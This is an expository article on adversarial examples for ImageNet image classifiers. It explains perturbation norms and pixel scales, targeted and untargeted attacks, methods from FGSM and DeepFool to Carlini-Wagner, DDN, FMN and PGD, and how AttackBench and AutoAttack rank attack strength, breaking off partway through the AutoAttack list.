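# Targeted and Untargeted Adversarial Examples on ImageNet: What the Size of a Perturbation Says About an Attack

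## What an adversarial example is and how its size is measured

An adversarial example is an input, usually a photograph, to which someone has made a small, deliberately computed change so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it. An image classifier is a program that gives each picture one label from a fixed list. An attacker takes a photograph that the classifier labels correctly and adds a faint pattern to its pixels. The classifier then gives the altered picture a wrong label, although a person may see no difference between the two. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues coined the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013).

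The perturbation, written δ, is the difference between the changed image and the original. Researchers often rank attacks, the procedures that compute δ, by how small a perturbation each one needs. Such a ranking means little unless we know whether the attack had to make the model predict a particular label, how many numbers make up the image, and the scale of those numbers.

### What an ImageNet classifier does

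ImageNet is a collection of labelled photographs, with about 14 million images in 2014. Attack researchers mostly use the subset from a yearly recognition contest. The contest's classification task has 1,000 object categories and one true label per photograph (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*). The organisers chose categories that don't contain one another, though objects in some of them look very much alike.

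A neural network trained on these photographs turns a picture's pixel values into 1,000 raw scores, called logits, one per label. The softmax function converts the logits z₁, …, z₁₀₀₀ into probabilities that add up to 1, using pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ). The model's answer is the label with the largest logit, which also has the largest probability. An attacker therefore only has to change which label has the largest logit, and the new label's probability need not be high. In one example from *Consensus-based optimization for closed-box adversarial attacks and a connection to evolution strategies* (2025), the model labels the original picture a goose with probability 99.9% and the altered picture a park bench with probability 18.9%.

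Each pixel of a colour image has three values, for red, green and blue. Many ImageNet networks take 224×224 images, which have 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values. The Inception network in *Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision* (2015) takes 299×299 images, which have 268,203 values. Most of the common architectures listed in *Receptive Field Refinement for Convolutional Neural Networks Reliably Improves Predictive Performance* (2022) use one of these two sizes. The main exception is the EfficientNet family, whose largest member takes 600×600 images. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) still used 224×224 images in its ImageNet experiments.

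Papers on adversarial examples often describe ImageNet as "high-resolution", as Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025) do in *Leveraging Generalizability of Image-to-Image Translation for Enhanced Adversarial Defense*, usually meaning 224×224 or 299×299 pixels. These images are large compared with those in CIFAR-10, a popular benchmark of 32×32 pictures with 3,072 values each, but much smaller than camera photographs. The seed photographs in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026) were 3,456×4,608 before they were scaled down, more than 300 times as many pixels as a 224×224 input.

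### Any wrong label, or a chosen one

Write x for the original image, y for its correct label and f(x) for the label that the model gives. An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any label other than the correct one:

f(x + δ) ≠ y

A targeted attack succeeds only if the model gives one label t, which the attacker chose in advance and which differs from y:

f(x + δ) = t

Every targeted success on a correctly classified image is also an untargeted success, because the target label t differs from the true label y. The reverse does not hold, because ImageNet has 999 wrong labels for each image, and an untargeted attack also succeeds if it produces one of the 998 other than t. The smallest untargeted perturbation is therefore the smallest of the 999 targeted minima, so it can never be larger than the minimum for a chosen target.

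That relation holds for the true minima, but a real attack's search can stop before reaching the minimum, so an untargeted run may return a larger perturbation than a targeted run on the same picture. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) describes an untargeted attack as a more efficient but often less accurate alternative to targeting each label in turn and keeping the closest result. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) uses a target only to steer the search and accepts any misclassification. A paper can therefore run targeted attacks but report untargeted success, so readers have to check which kind of success it counts.

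The definition requires a correctly classified image because a misclassified one already meets the condition f(x) ≠ y without any perturbation. Carlini and Wagner point out that for a classifier with 80% accuracy, a fifth of the easiest-target attacks would have size zero. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues avoid this by computing success rates only over images that the model originally classifies correctly. Some definitions, including the one in *Random Logit Scaling* (2026), compare the model's new answer with its old answer instead of the true label. The two comparisons agree when the old answer was correct.

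The difficulty of a targeted attack also depends on how t is chosen. Carlini and Wagner tried three rules: a random wrong label, the wrong label that proved easiest to reach, and the one that proved hardest. On ImageNet, they saved computing time by approximating the easiest and hardest labels from a sample of 100. Other researchers use the least-likely target, which is the label the model gives the lowest probability on the original image.

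### Norms and their units

A norm summarizes the whole perturbation as one number. For an image with n values, each between 0 and 1, δᵢ is the change to the i-th value. The table gives five common measures and their results for two perturbations of a 224×224 colour image. The first perturbation changes every value by 8/255, and the second changes only one value, also by 8/255.

| Measure | Formula | Every value changes | One value changes |
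|---|---|---|---|
| L0 norm | number of i with δᵢ ≠ 0 | 150,528 | 1 |
| L2 norm | √(Σ δᵢ²) | 12.2 | 0.031 |
| L∞ norm | largest \|δᵢ\| | 0.031 | 0.031 |
| Mean squared error | (Σ δᵢ²) / n | 0.00098 | 0.0000000065 |
| Root-mean-square change | √(Σ δᵢ² / n) | 0.031 | 0.00008 |

The two perturbations have the same L∞ norm, but their L2 norms differ by a factor of 388, the square root of 150,528. The L0 norm is a count, but conventions vary on what to count. Carlini and Wagner count pixels rather than individual colour values, so a pixel whose three colours all change adds 1 to their total.

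For the first perturbation, the sum of squares is 150,528 × (8/255)² ≈ 148.2, so the L2 norm is about 12.2. More generally, if none of the n values changes by more than ε, the L2 norm is at most ε√n, and it equals ε√n only when every value changes by the full ε. The appendix of *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes* (2025) similarly converts an L∞ limit of 3/255 on 224×224 images to a worst-case L2 norm of about 5. Without intermediate rounding, the result is 4.6.

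Mean squared error and root-mean-square change carry the same information as the L2 norm once n is known:

mean squared error = (L2 norm)² / n

root-mean-square change = (L2 norm) / √n

Carlini and Wagner describe the L2 norm as "root-mean-square" distance, which can mislead readers because their formula does not divide by n. On a 224×224 colour image, confusing the two measures produces an error of the same factor of 388.

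The measured size of a perturbation also depends on the pixel scale. Ordinary image files store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and many programs divide by 255 to get a range from 0 to 1. A change of 8/255 on the 0–1 scale is therefore eight steps in the stored format. On the 0–255 scale, the same perturbation has an L∞ norm of 8 and an L2 norm of about 3,104, both 255 times larger, and its mean squared error is 255², or 65,025, times larger. Carlini and Wagner avoid confusion by stating that a change from full-on to full-off counts as 1.0, "not 255". Writing a limit as 8/255 also makes the scale clear.

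The L2 norm also depends on image size. Changing every value by 8/255 gives a norm of 1.7 at 32×32 and 16.2 at 299×299. Readers therefore need both the pixel scale and the image size to interpret an L2 norm. For example, a norm of 12 at 224×224 could be a change of about eight steps in every value on the 0–1 scale. On the 0–255 scale, it could be a change of twelve steps in a single value, or an average change of 0.03 steps, which is too fine for an ordinary image file to store.

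### The first attacks, 2013 and 2014

The habit of reporting an L2 norm goes back to the first attack on deep image classifiers. Szegedy and colleagues set out to find the closest image to x that a network would label t. In the notation above, they wanted to

minimise ‖δ‖₂, subject to f(x + δ) = t and every pixel value of x + δ staying between 0 and 1.

This problem is hard to solve exactly, so they replaced it with an easier one. They used L-BFGS, a standard numerical optimiser, to minimise a weighted sum of the size of δ and a loss that falls as the network becomes more confident in t. They then adjusted the weight to find the smallest δ they could that made the network assign the label t. For a neural network, this method finds a perturbation that works but is not guaranteed to be the smallest.

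"Intriguing properties of neural networks" shows altered pictures that AlexNet, an early ImageNet network, labelled "ostrich" in every case. It reports an average distortion of 0.006508 over 64 examples, which is a root-mean-square change on the 0–1 scale, equal to about 1.7 of the 255 steps. The L2 norm depends on n, the number of items over which the squared changes are averaged. The paper defines n as the number of pixels, but it does so in a passage about grey-scale digits, where each pixel has only one value. For a 224×224 colour picture, the L2 norm is about 2.5 if n means all 150,528 colour values, or about 1.5 if it means the 50,176 pixels.

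Their experiments on MNIST, a set of 28×28-pixel images of handwritten digits, showed that the effect of a perturbation depends on its direction as well as its size. Perturbations with an average root-mean-square change of 0.058 made one small network misclassify every image, while random noise of nearly twice that size, 0.1, caused the same network no errors.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, found a useful direction in a single step. Their fast gradient sign method computes the gradient of the training loss J with respect to the pixels, which gives for each value the direction that makes the correct label fit worse. It then moves every value by the same amount ε in that direction:

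δ = ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here θ stands for the network's parameters. To explain why such a crude step works, they start with a score that is a weighted sum of the pixel values. If each value moves by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the score rises by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. Each contribution is tiny, but all 150,528 of them raise the score. As written, the method is untargeted. To target a label t, the attacker steps in the direction that lowers the loss for t.

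Goodfellow and colleagues set ε to .007 in their ImageNet demonstration on GoogLeNet, which they describe as the smallest bit of an 8-bit image after the network converts the pixels. On a 0–1 scale, that step would be 1/255, or about .004. The same paper uses ε = .25 on MNIST with pixels from 0 to 1, and ε = .1 on CIFAR-10 after preprocessing that leaves a standard deviation of roughly 0.5. Comparing these three limits requires the details of pixel scaling in the paper's footnotes and captions.

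Both attacks need the gradient, which requires access to the inside of the network. The US standards institute NIST (2025) defines a white-box attack as one where the attacker has full knowledge of the system, and a black-box attack as one where the attacker has little or no knowledge of it and can at most send inputs and read the outputs. Some black-box attackers see the model's scores, while others see only its final label.

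Goodfellow and colleagues also used their one-step attack for defence. In adversarial training, developers train a model on adversarial examples with their correct labels, so that an attacker needs larger perturbations to fool it. Szegedy and colleagues had tried this on a small scale, but their optimiser needed a lot of computation for each example, and the one-step method made the idea practical. On MNIST, with ε = .25, adversarial training cut a network's error rate on one-step adversarial examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues measured the mean squared error that an attack needed to succeed on 90% of images, for three datasets at four resolutions each. In 11 of the 12 cases, an adversarially trained model required the largest error. A large norm may therefore be due to the model's resistance as much as to a weak attack.

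### Three views of what makes an attack better

Researchers still disagree about whether to judge an attack by the smallest perturbation it finds or by how often it succeeds within a set limit ε. The first approach follows Szegedy and colleagues, who in 2013 fixed the label and made the perturbation as small as they could. The second follows Goodfellow and colleagues, who in 2014 fixed the size of the step and tested whether the model would fail. Scionis and colleagues object that a single limit can mislead, because one model may resist small perturbations better than another but large ones worse. Other researchers distrust both measures because a norm adds up pixel changes, which is not how people see pictures. These researchers want to measure visible change directly. Carlini and Wagner, who measured their own attacks by norms, conceded that no distance metric matches human perception perfectly.

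## The view that the smallest perturbation marks the best attack

For any photograph and classifier, there is a shortest distance from the photograph to an image that the classifier gets wrong. This distance depends only on the photograph and the classifier. Researchers who rank attacks by norm treat an attack as a way of measuring this distance, so for them the best attack is the one that measures it most accurately.

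The minimum-norm problem, which Szegedy and colleagues posed for a chosen label t, is to find the smallest perturbation δ for which the model f gives f(x + δ) = t on a photograph x. The untargeted version requires only f(x + δ) ≠ y, where y is the correct label. Let d* be the length of the smallest perturbation that works. If an attack returns a perturbation of length 0.8 that fools the model, then d* is at most 0.8. If a second attack on the same photograph, model and label returns one of length 0.5, then d* is at most 0.5, and the first attack overshot by at least 0.3. We can therefore tell which attack came closer without knowing d*.

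Every successful attack therefore gives an upper bound on d*. A lower bound requires a proof that no perturbation below some length works. Carlini and Wagner wrote in 2016 that such proofs are sound but much harder to carry out, and that all attempts up to then had required approximations.

Carlini and Wagner's case study of defensive distillation shows that a loose upper bound can make a network seem more robust than it is. This defence trains a network on the softened output probabilities of an earlier network. Its inventors reported that it cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner's attacks succeeded on every image, finding small perturbations that the earlier attacks had missed. On CIFAR-10, distillation raised the average L2 norm for the easiest target from 0.17 to 0.36, which is still only about 1.7 of the 255 steps per colour value.

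Measuring distances also saves computation, as Pintor, Brendel and colleagues (2021) point out in *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints*. Once an attack has returned a distance for each photograph, the evaluator can calculate the model's accuracy at any limit ε without running the attack again. More computation can only lower these distances. Scionis and colleagues use this fact to compare a new defence with an established one more quickly. If the new defence does worse at every limit under a brief attack than the old one did under a much longer attack, they reject it without further testing. The reverse result would be inconclusive, because a stronger attack might still lower the new defence's accuracy.

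### DeepFool: stepping to the nearest boundary

The minimum-norm problem is hard to optimise because the predicted label changes in jumps and so has no useful gradient. DeepFool, which Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard introduced in 2015, avoids this by using the logits and treating the network as linear at each step. Labib, Mondal and colleagues (2023) restate the algorithm in *Tailoring Adversarial Attacks on Deep Neural Networks for Targeted Class Manipulation*.

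The classifier switches from label y to label k at the point where their logits are equal. Let mₖ = zₖ − z_y be the amount by which k leads, which is negative while y is winning, and let wₖ be the gradient of mₖ with respect to the pixels. If the logits were exactly linear, the boundary between y and k would be flat, and its distance from the image would be |mₖ| / ‖wₖ‖₂. DeepFool repeats the following steps:

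1. Compute mₖ and wₖ for every wrong label k.
2. Pick the label with the smallest |mₖ| / ‖wₖ‖₂.
3. Move the image by (|mₖ| / ‖wₖ‖₂²) · wₖ, which is a step of exactly that length, straight towards the boundary.
4. Stop if the label has changed. Otherwise start again from the new image.

DeepFool's perturbation is the sum of all its steps. The nearest boundary may not belong to the label with the second-highest logit. Suppose one wrong label's logit trails the top logit by 2 and its gradient wₖ has length 4, while another's trails by 3 and its gradient has length 10. Dividing each gap by the gradient's length gives estimated distances of 0.5 and 0.3, so DeepFool steps toward the label that trails by 3, even though its logit is lower.

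An image produced by DeepFool usually lies barely across the decision boundary. In an ImageNet example from Labib and colleagues, DeepFool changes the label of a goose image to albatross, with a probability of 48.57% against 48.51% for goose. Their targeted version always steps towards the boundary with the chosen target instead of comparing labels. It can also continue until the target's probability passes a set threshold, and it gets the same image classified as a mongoose with 95.10% probability.

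DeepFool is fast, but it stops at the first wrong label. Real decision boundaries are curved, so its steps may add up to a longer path than necessary, and the algorithm doesn't search for a shorter one afterward. When Carlini and Wagner ran it on the Inception network, its untargeted perturbations had an average L2 norm of 0.91, compared with 0.32 for their own attack.

### Carlini and Wagner: trading distance against success

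Carlini and Wagner went back to the approach of Szegedy and colleagues, who had added a penalty for failure to the size of the perturbation. They minimise

‖δ‖₂² + c · g(x + δ),

where c is a positive constant and g is a penalty that reaches zero when the model predicts the target. (Their paper calls the penalty f, the letter used above for the classifier.) They tried seven penalties and chose one based on the logits:

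g(x′) = max( max over i ≠ t of zᵢ(x′) − zₜ(x′), −κ )

With κ = 0, the penalty is the amount by which the largest other logit exceeds the target's, and it is zero once the target's logit is the largest. With κ = 5, the penalty keeps falling until the target's logit leads by 5. A larger κ gives a more confident error and usually a larger perturbation. Carlini and Wagner use a larger κ to make examples that also fool a second model. The norm from a run with a high κ therefore doesn't show how small a perturbation the attack could have found.

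The optimiser must also keep every pixel value between 0 and 1. Clipping the values after each step upsets optimisers that carry momentum from one step to the next. Clipping them inside the objective can leave a pixel stuck beyond the limit, where the gradient is zero. Carlini and Wagner instead write each pixel value of the altered image as ½(tanh(wᵢ) + 1), so that

δᵢ = ½(tanh(wᵢ) + 1) − xᵢ.

Since tanh always lies between −1 and 1, the pixel value stays between 0 and 1 for any wᵢ, so the optimiser can change wᵢ freely.

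The attack also needs a value for the constant c. The optimiser stays near the photograph and never reaches the target if c is too small, but does little to limit the distance if c is too large. On MNIST, values below 0.1 rarely worked, while values above 1 always worked but gave larger perturbations. The attack therefore searches for the smallest c that succeeds, lowering c after a success and raising it after a failure. When Carlini and Wagner compared penalties, they used 20 rounds of this search with 10,000 optimiser steps in each, or 200,000 steps per image. They also suggest restarting from random points near the photograph, because gradient descent can get stuck in a poor local minimum. At the end they round the pixels to whole values.

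### Why cross-entropy did worse

Earlier work had mostly used cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the target's probability, for g. On MNIST with random targets, cross-entropy gave an average L2 norm of 4.35, about 25% larger than the 3.47 given by the logit penalty. Both succeeded on every image.

Carlini and Wagner attribute the problem to c. Gradient descent leaves the photograph only if c times the slope of g outweighs the penalty for moving. They followed straight lines from photographs to adversarial examples and found that the target's logit rises almost linearly, so its probability follows an S-shaped curve that is almost flat at first and then steep. They report an average slope of 2⁻²⁰ near the photograph and 2⁻¹ at the closest adversarial example. A constant large enough to start the search is therefore about half a million times too large by the end, and the optimiser lowers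 g quickly while doing little to keep the distance small. The logit penalty falls at a fairly steady rate, so one value of c suits the whole path.

This argument works best for penalties that use the probability itself, and Carlini and Wagner apply it to one of those before extending it to cross-entropy. In exact arithmetic, cross-entropy equals log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ) − zₜ, and the logarithm removes most of the flatness near the photograph. That probably explains why cross-entropy still reached every target when the raw-probability penalties often failed. But cross-entropy keeps falling after the label has changed, so the optimiser can keep enlarging the perturbation to gain confidence, whereas the logit penalty with κ = 0 stops falling at the boundary. The cross-entropy gradient can also round to zero when stored as a 32-bit number, as it did on a distilled network with very large logits.

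The same experiment shows how ranking attacks by average norm can mislead. For the hardest targets, one of the probability-based penalties succeeded on only 18% of the images, and its average norm over those successes was 2.93. The logit penalty succeeded on all the images, with an average norm of 6.03. Averaging only over successes can make an attack look better for having failed on difficult images, so a fair comparison has to count each failure as a very large distance.

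### Adapting the radius instead of the constant

Searching for c takes a lot of computation because the attack has to be run once for every value tried, and the search has to be repeated for each image. Rony and colleagues removed the constant in their decoupled direction and norm attack, DDN (2018). DDN keeps a radius ε and sets the length of the perturbation to ε after every gradient step. It shrinks ε by a small fraction if the resulting image fools the model and enlarges ε if it doesn't. The perturbed image therefore moves back and forth across the decision boundary while the direction of the perturbation improves.

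DDN uses cross-entropy, but changes in the gradient's size cause it much less trouble than they caused Carlini and Wagner, because DDN uses only the gradient's direction. A small gradient near the photograph gives the same size of step as a large one near the boundary.

Pintor and colleagues extended the idea to other norms in their fast minimum-norm attack, FMN. It starts at the photograph with a radius of zero and uses the margin L, the correct label's logit minus the largest other logit, which is negative once the attack has succeeded. Each round first updates the radius:

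- If the attack has not yet fooled the model, it sets ε to the current length of δ plus L / ‖∇L‖₂. This is DeepFool's estimate of the distance still to go.
- If it has succeeded before but the current image fails, it raises ε by a small fraction γ.
- If the current image succeeds, it records δ if this is the shortest so far and lowers ε by the fraction γ, or to the shortest length found if that is smaller.

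It then moves δ a set distance in the direction that lowers L, scales δ down to length ε if it is longer, and clips the pixels to the valid range. Both γ and the step size shrink over the run, so the oscillations across the boundary get smaller. A targeted version replaces L with the highest score among the other classes minus the target class's score.

Unlike DDN, FMN does not stretch a short perturbation to the full radius. Pintor and colleagues argue that constant rescaling hinders the attack under norms other than L2, especially those that favour changing few pixels. In their experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, FMN almost always found perturbations as small as or smaller than those of its competitors, and it usually took less time. Under the L2 norm, though, it was about as good as the existing attacks.

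### Attacks that see only the label

All of the algorithms above need gradients, which a label-only attacker does not have. Small changes to the original photograph are of little use at first, because the label stays the same and so does not show which direction is better. Label-only attacks therefore start from an image that the model already gets wrong and move it towards the photograph.

Boundary Attack, from Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), takes small random steps along the boundary and keeps those that bring the image closer to the photograph without losing the wrong label. HopSkipJump, from Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), uses its queries more efficiently. It finds the boundary by repeatedly halving the line between the current image and the photograph. It then tries many tiny random changes there and uses the resulting labels to estimate which direction leads deeper into the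 wrong-label region. It takes a step in that direction and searches for the boundary again, this time closer to the photograph.

An untargeted attack can start from random noise, since the model will almost always give noise a label other than the original image's correct one. A targeted attack needs a starting image with one chosen label out of 1,000, which noise is very unlikely to get, so it starts from a photograph of the target class. That photograph is usually far from the original in L2 norm.

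An attack that starts from a misclassified image and moves it closer to the original has succeeded before its first step, so its success rate is not very informative unless the evaluator limits the distance. Researchers instead report the median or mean norm of the perturbation after a given number of queries. Each figure is still an upper bound on the minimum distance d*, but it depends on the query count, and the ranking of attacks may change between 1,000 and 20,000 queries.

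Starting from an adversarial image can also help gradient-based attacks, and FMN offers this as an option. It first runs ten steps of binary search between the photograph and the starting image, which locates the boundary to within about a thousandth of the distance between them, and then continues as usual.

### AttackBench and the Attack Optimality Index

A smaller norm is fair evidence of a better attack only if both attacks had the same model, images and computing budget, and papers that introduce attacks have often not met these conditions. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) lists the usual faults: papers use different models and measures, software libraries rewrite attacks without checking them against the original code, and some attacks get extra restarts or tuning.

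Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) built *AttackBench* to remove these differences. They tested 102 implementations of 20 gradient-based attacks, all untargeted, with default settings. Each attack could make at most 2,000 forward and backward passes through the model per image, enough for about 1,000 ordinary gradient steps. The benchmark keeps the closest adversarial example an attack finds within this limit, even if the attack would have returned a later, more distant one.

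Attacks that work at a fixed limit had to be adapted before the benchmark could include them. For the L2 norm, the benchmark first runs such an attack at ε = 1. It doubles the limit after a failure or halves it after a success until it has one limit that works and one that doesn't, then narrows the gap by binary search. It allows ten runs in total, which share the 2,000 passes.

For each image, the benchmark then takes the smallest distance that any attack in the pool found. It treats these distances as the results of a hypothetical best attack. Next, it draws a robustness curve for each attack, showing the share of images that the model still classifies correctly at each limit ε. A better attack lowers the curve at smaller values of ε, leaving a smaller area under it.

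The score compares an attack's area with that of the imaginary best attack. Cinà and colleagues call it local optimality, and Scionis and colleagues call it the Attack Optimality Index (AOI):

AOI = (ρ(0) · ε₀ − A) / (ρ(0) · ε₀ − A*)

ρ(0) is the model's accuracy without any attack, and ε₀ is the smallest limit at which no image is still correctly classified under the best distances. A is the area under the attack's curve from 0 to ε₀, and A* is the area under the curve of the best distances. An attack scores 0 if it never succeeds below ε₀ and 1 if it matches the best curve throughout. The benchmark ranks attacks by their average score over models.

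Suppose two attacks try to fool a model on four photographs, all of which it classifies correctly at first.

| Photograph | Norm from attack A | Norm from attack B | Best distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The largest best distance is 1.0, so ε₀ = 1.0. Since ρ(0) is 1, ρ(0) · ε₀ is also 1.0. Each photograph adds a quarter of its distance to the area under the curve, and any distance above 1.0 counts as 1.0.

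- Best distances: (0.2 + 0.4 + 0.6 + 1.0) / 4 = 0.55
- Attack A: (0.2 + 0.4 + 0.9 + 1.0) / 4 = 0.625
- Attack B: (0.3 + 0.5 + 0.6 + 1.0) / 4 = 0.60

The AOI of attack A is (1 − 0.625) / (1 − 0.55) = 0.83, and that of attack B is (1 − 0.60) / (1 − 0.55) = 0.89. Attack B scores higher overall, although A would rank higher at a single limit of 0.45, where it fools the model on two photographs and B on only one. A's result on the fourth photograph does not lower its score relative to B's, because the score excludes everything beyond ε₀.

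### The ImageNet ranking

For ImageNet, Cinà and colleagues used 5,000 validation images and four models, one undefended ResNet-50 and three adversarially trained networks. The five best attacks under the L2 norm were:

| Attack | How it works | Average AOI | Passes per image | Runtime (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDN | adapts the radius | 98.6% | 2,000 | 336 |
| APGDₜ | fixed limit, tries several targets | 98.1% | 1,320 | 325 |
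| BIM | fixed limit, repeated gradient steps | 97.3% | 1,990 | 1,252 |
| FMN | adapts the radius | 97.1% | 2,000 | 363 |
| APGD | fixed limit, adjusts its own step size | 95.9% | 1,990 | 334 |

Three of the five are fixed-limit attacks that reached the list through the benchmark's search for the smallest working ε, so an attack can do well at minimising the norm without being designed for it. Nearly all the leading attacks across the benchmark normalise or project the gradient, as DDN and FMN do, and none of the top-ranked ones uses a fixed step size.

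Carlini and Wagner's attack is not in the top five on either ImageNet or CIFAR-10. The benchmark limited it to 2,000 passes, including its search for c and all its gradient steps, which is a small fraction of what its inventors had used. Its absence therefore shows that it is inefficient, but not how small a perturbation it could find with more time. DeepFool is fast but worse at finding small perturbations. On CIFAR-10 under the L2 norm, the better of its two listed implementations scored 40.6% and took 21 seconds, while DDN scored 92.9% and took 278 seconds. The AttackBench website says that the best attack finds more minimally perturbed examples "with fewer queries and less time". The AOI measures only distances, so the results list passes and runtime separately.

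The differences between these five attacks are small compared with those between implementations of the same attack. APGD scored 95.9% in a library called AdvLib but 36.2% in its inventors' code. Cinà and colleagues noticed that the original code used cross-entropy, while AdvLib used a loss based on differences between logits. They did not test whether the loss alone caused the gap, but that explanation fits what Carlini and Wagner found eight years earlier. On CIFAR-10, under the L1 norm, which adds up the absolute changes, APGD fell from about 91% to 26% in another library, whose version restarted five times instead of once and ran out of passes before it could try smaller limits.

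An attack can also score high when its perturbations are considerably longer than the best ones. The curve runs up to ε₀, and the single most resistant image sets ε₀. Suppose the average best distance is a tenth of ε₀. An attack whose perturbations are all twice as long as the best would still score about (1 − 0.2) / (1 − 0.1), or 89%. On the same assumption, DDN's 98.6% would mean perturbations about 13% longer than the best on average, and APGD's 95.9% about 37% longer.

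### Optimal only within the pool

Scionis and colleagues state that optimality is relative to a chosen pool of attacks, and the score does not use the true minimum d*. A score of 1 means that no other attack in the pool did better at any limit. A new attack could still lower the best distances.

A new attack can even change the order of the old ones. If we add an attack C to the worked example, with norms of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 on the four photographs, C has the best distance on every photograph and ε₀ falls from 1.0 to 0.5. The area becomes 0.275 under the best curve, 0.40 under A's and 0.45 under B's. A's score drops to (0.5 − 0.40) / (0.5 − 0.275) = 0.44 and B's to 0.22. A now ranks above B, although the perturbations from both attacks are unchanged. A's advantage was on the two easy photographs, and the shorter range gives those more weight.

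No attack in AttackBench scored 100% on average, so combining several attacks gives tighter bounds than any one of them. In 2026, Scionis and colleagues built ensembles by dividing a set number of passes among attacks, restarts and targeted runs to raise the average AOI. On the five ImageNet models held back for testing, their 12,000-pass ensemble scored between 98.4% and 99.6% under the L2 norm, while AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, scored between 93.7% and 96.8%. DDN, which had come first in AttackBench, was in their pool but received no passes in any of the L2 ensembles. The models and the pool were different from AttackBench's, and an attack that is good everywhere adds little to an ensemble if the others already do as well on the same images. The two studies' percentages can't be compared, because each study measured against its own best distances.

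A larger pool helps less if its attacks share a weakness. Scionis and colleagues used only gradient-based attacks and acknowledge that these do not fairly test defences that hide or distort the gradient. Pintor and colleagues observe that most attacks are small variations of the same technique and tend to fail together, as projected-gradient attacks all did against a defence called Ensemble Diversity. On such a model, the smallest perturbation found by any attack in the pool could be far larger than the true minimum, even with several attacks scoring close to 1.

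## The view that success within a fixed limit marks the best attack

Suppose an attacker may change each colour value in a photograph by up to four of its 255 steps. Attack A fools a model on 60 of 100 photographs, usually with changes of a single step, but would need more than four steps on the other 40. Attack B uses all four steps every time and fools the model on 70. Under these rules, B is the better attack because it fools the model on ten more photographs, and perturbation size within the limit doesn't count.

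Security researchers call such rules a threat model. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) defines it as the set of all valid images within a distance ε of the original. An attack succeeds on a photograph if it finds any misclassified image in that set. The model's robust accuracy is the share of test photographs that it still classifies correctly under attack, so a stronger attack gives a lower figure. Every photograph counts once, including those on which the attack fails, so failing on difficult images does not improve an attack's result.

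Fixed limits also match the way developers build robust models. Singh, Croce and Hein (2023), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, write adversarial training as a search for network parameters θ that

minimise the sum over training images of max J(θ, x + δ, y), where the maximum is over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

J is again the training loss. A developer who has trained a network with ε = 4/255 wants to know whether the training worked at 4/255.

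### Projected gradient descent

The attacker's task is the inner part of that formula, which is to make the loss as large as possible without leaving the permitted set. The usual method is projected gradient descent, PGD, which Kurakin, Madry and their colleagues introduced. It repeats Goodfellow and colleagues' one-step attack with smaller steps. Under the L∞ norm, each round computes

xₖ₊₁ = P( xₖ + α · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, xₖ, y)) ),

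where α is the step size and P, the projection, moves the image back to the nearest permitted one. If a colour value starts at 100 and the limit is four steps, P keeps it between 96 and 104. A value that starts at 2 has to stay between 0 and 6, because pixels can't go below zero. Under the L2 norm, P shortens δ to length ε whenever it gets longer, and the steps follow the gradient itself instead of its sign.

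PGD often starts from a random point in the permitted set. BIM, an older variant included in AttackBench's ranking, starts from the photograph and takes T steps of size ε/T, so it can't overshoot the limit. Tao, Long and colleagues (2025) point out in *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* that steps based only on the gradient's sign may fail to converge even on simple convex problems. A failed PGD run therefore doesn't prove that the model is safe within ε.

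Croce and Hein found three faults in the standard method. Its step size is fixed, it doesn't adjust to the number of rounds left, and it doesn't respond when progress stops. In their tests, the loss levelled off after a few rounds unless the steps were extremely small, so running many rounds was poor evidence of a strong attack. Their replacement, Auto-PGD (APGD), starts with a step size of 2ε and checks its progress at set checkpoints, which in a 100-round run fall at rounds 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. At each checkpoint, APGD halves the step size if fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss has not improved since the last checkpoint and the step size was not halved then. After halving, it continues from the best point so far.

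The loss needed a repair too. A developer can multiply all the logits by 1,000 without changing a single label, and that can be enough to make cross-entropy gradients vanish. Carlini and Wagner's logit difference avoids this, but its size still depends on the scale of the logits. Croce and Hein divide the difference by another one:

DLR = −(z_y − largest other logit) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎)

Here z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the largest and third-largest logits, and DLR stands for difference of logits ratio. If the correct label's logit is 10 and the next two are 8 and 5, the loss is −2/5. Multiplying every logit by 1,000 does not change the loss.

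Across 43 models trained for L∞ robustness, the best version of PGD with cross-entropy reduced average robust accuracy to 54.84%. APGD reduced it to 54.00% with the same loss and to 48.53% with the DLR loss. The new loss therefore lowered accuracy much more than the new step sizes did.

### AutoAttack

Even a good attack can fail badly on a particular model, so Croce and Hein combined four attacks under the name AutoAttack. All their settings are fixed, which stops evaluators from tuning them, or neglecting to tune them, for each new defence. The parts are:

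1. APGD with cross-entropy, untargeted, for 100 rounds.
2. APGD with a targeted form of the DLR loss, run once for each of nine target labels.
3. FAB, the fast adaptive boundary attack, also run for nine targets. FAB is a minimum-norm attack that treats the boundary as flat at each step, as DeepFool does. It succeeds here if the distance it finds is at most ε.
4. Square Attack, a black-box attack that sees only the model's scores. It makes up to 5,000 queries with random changes and uses no gradients.

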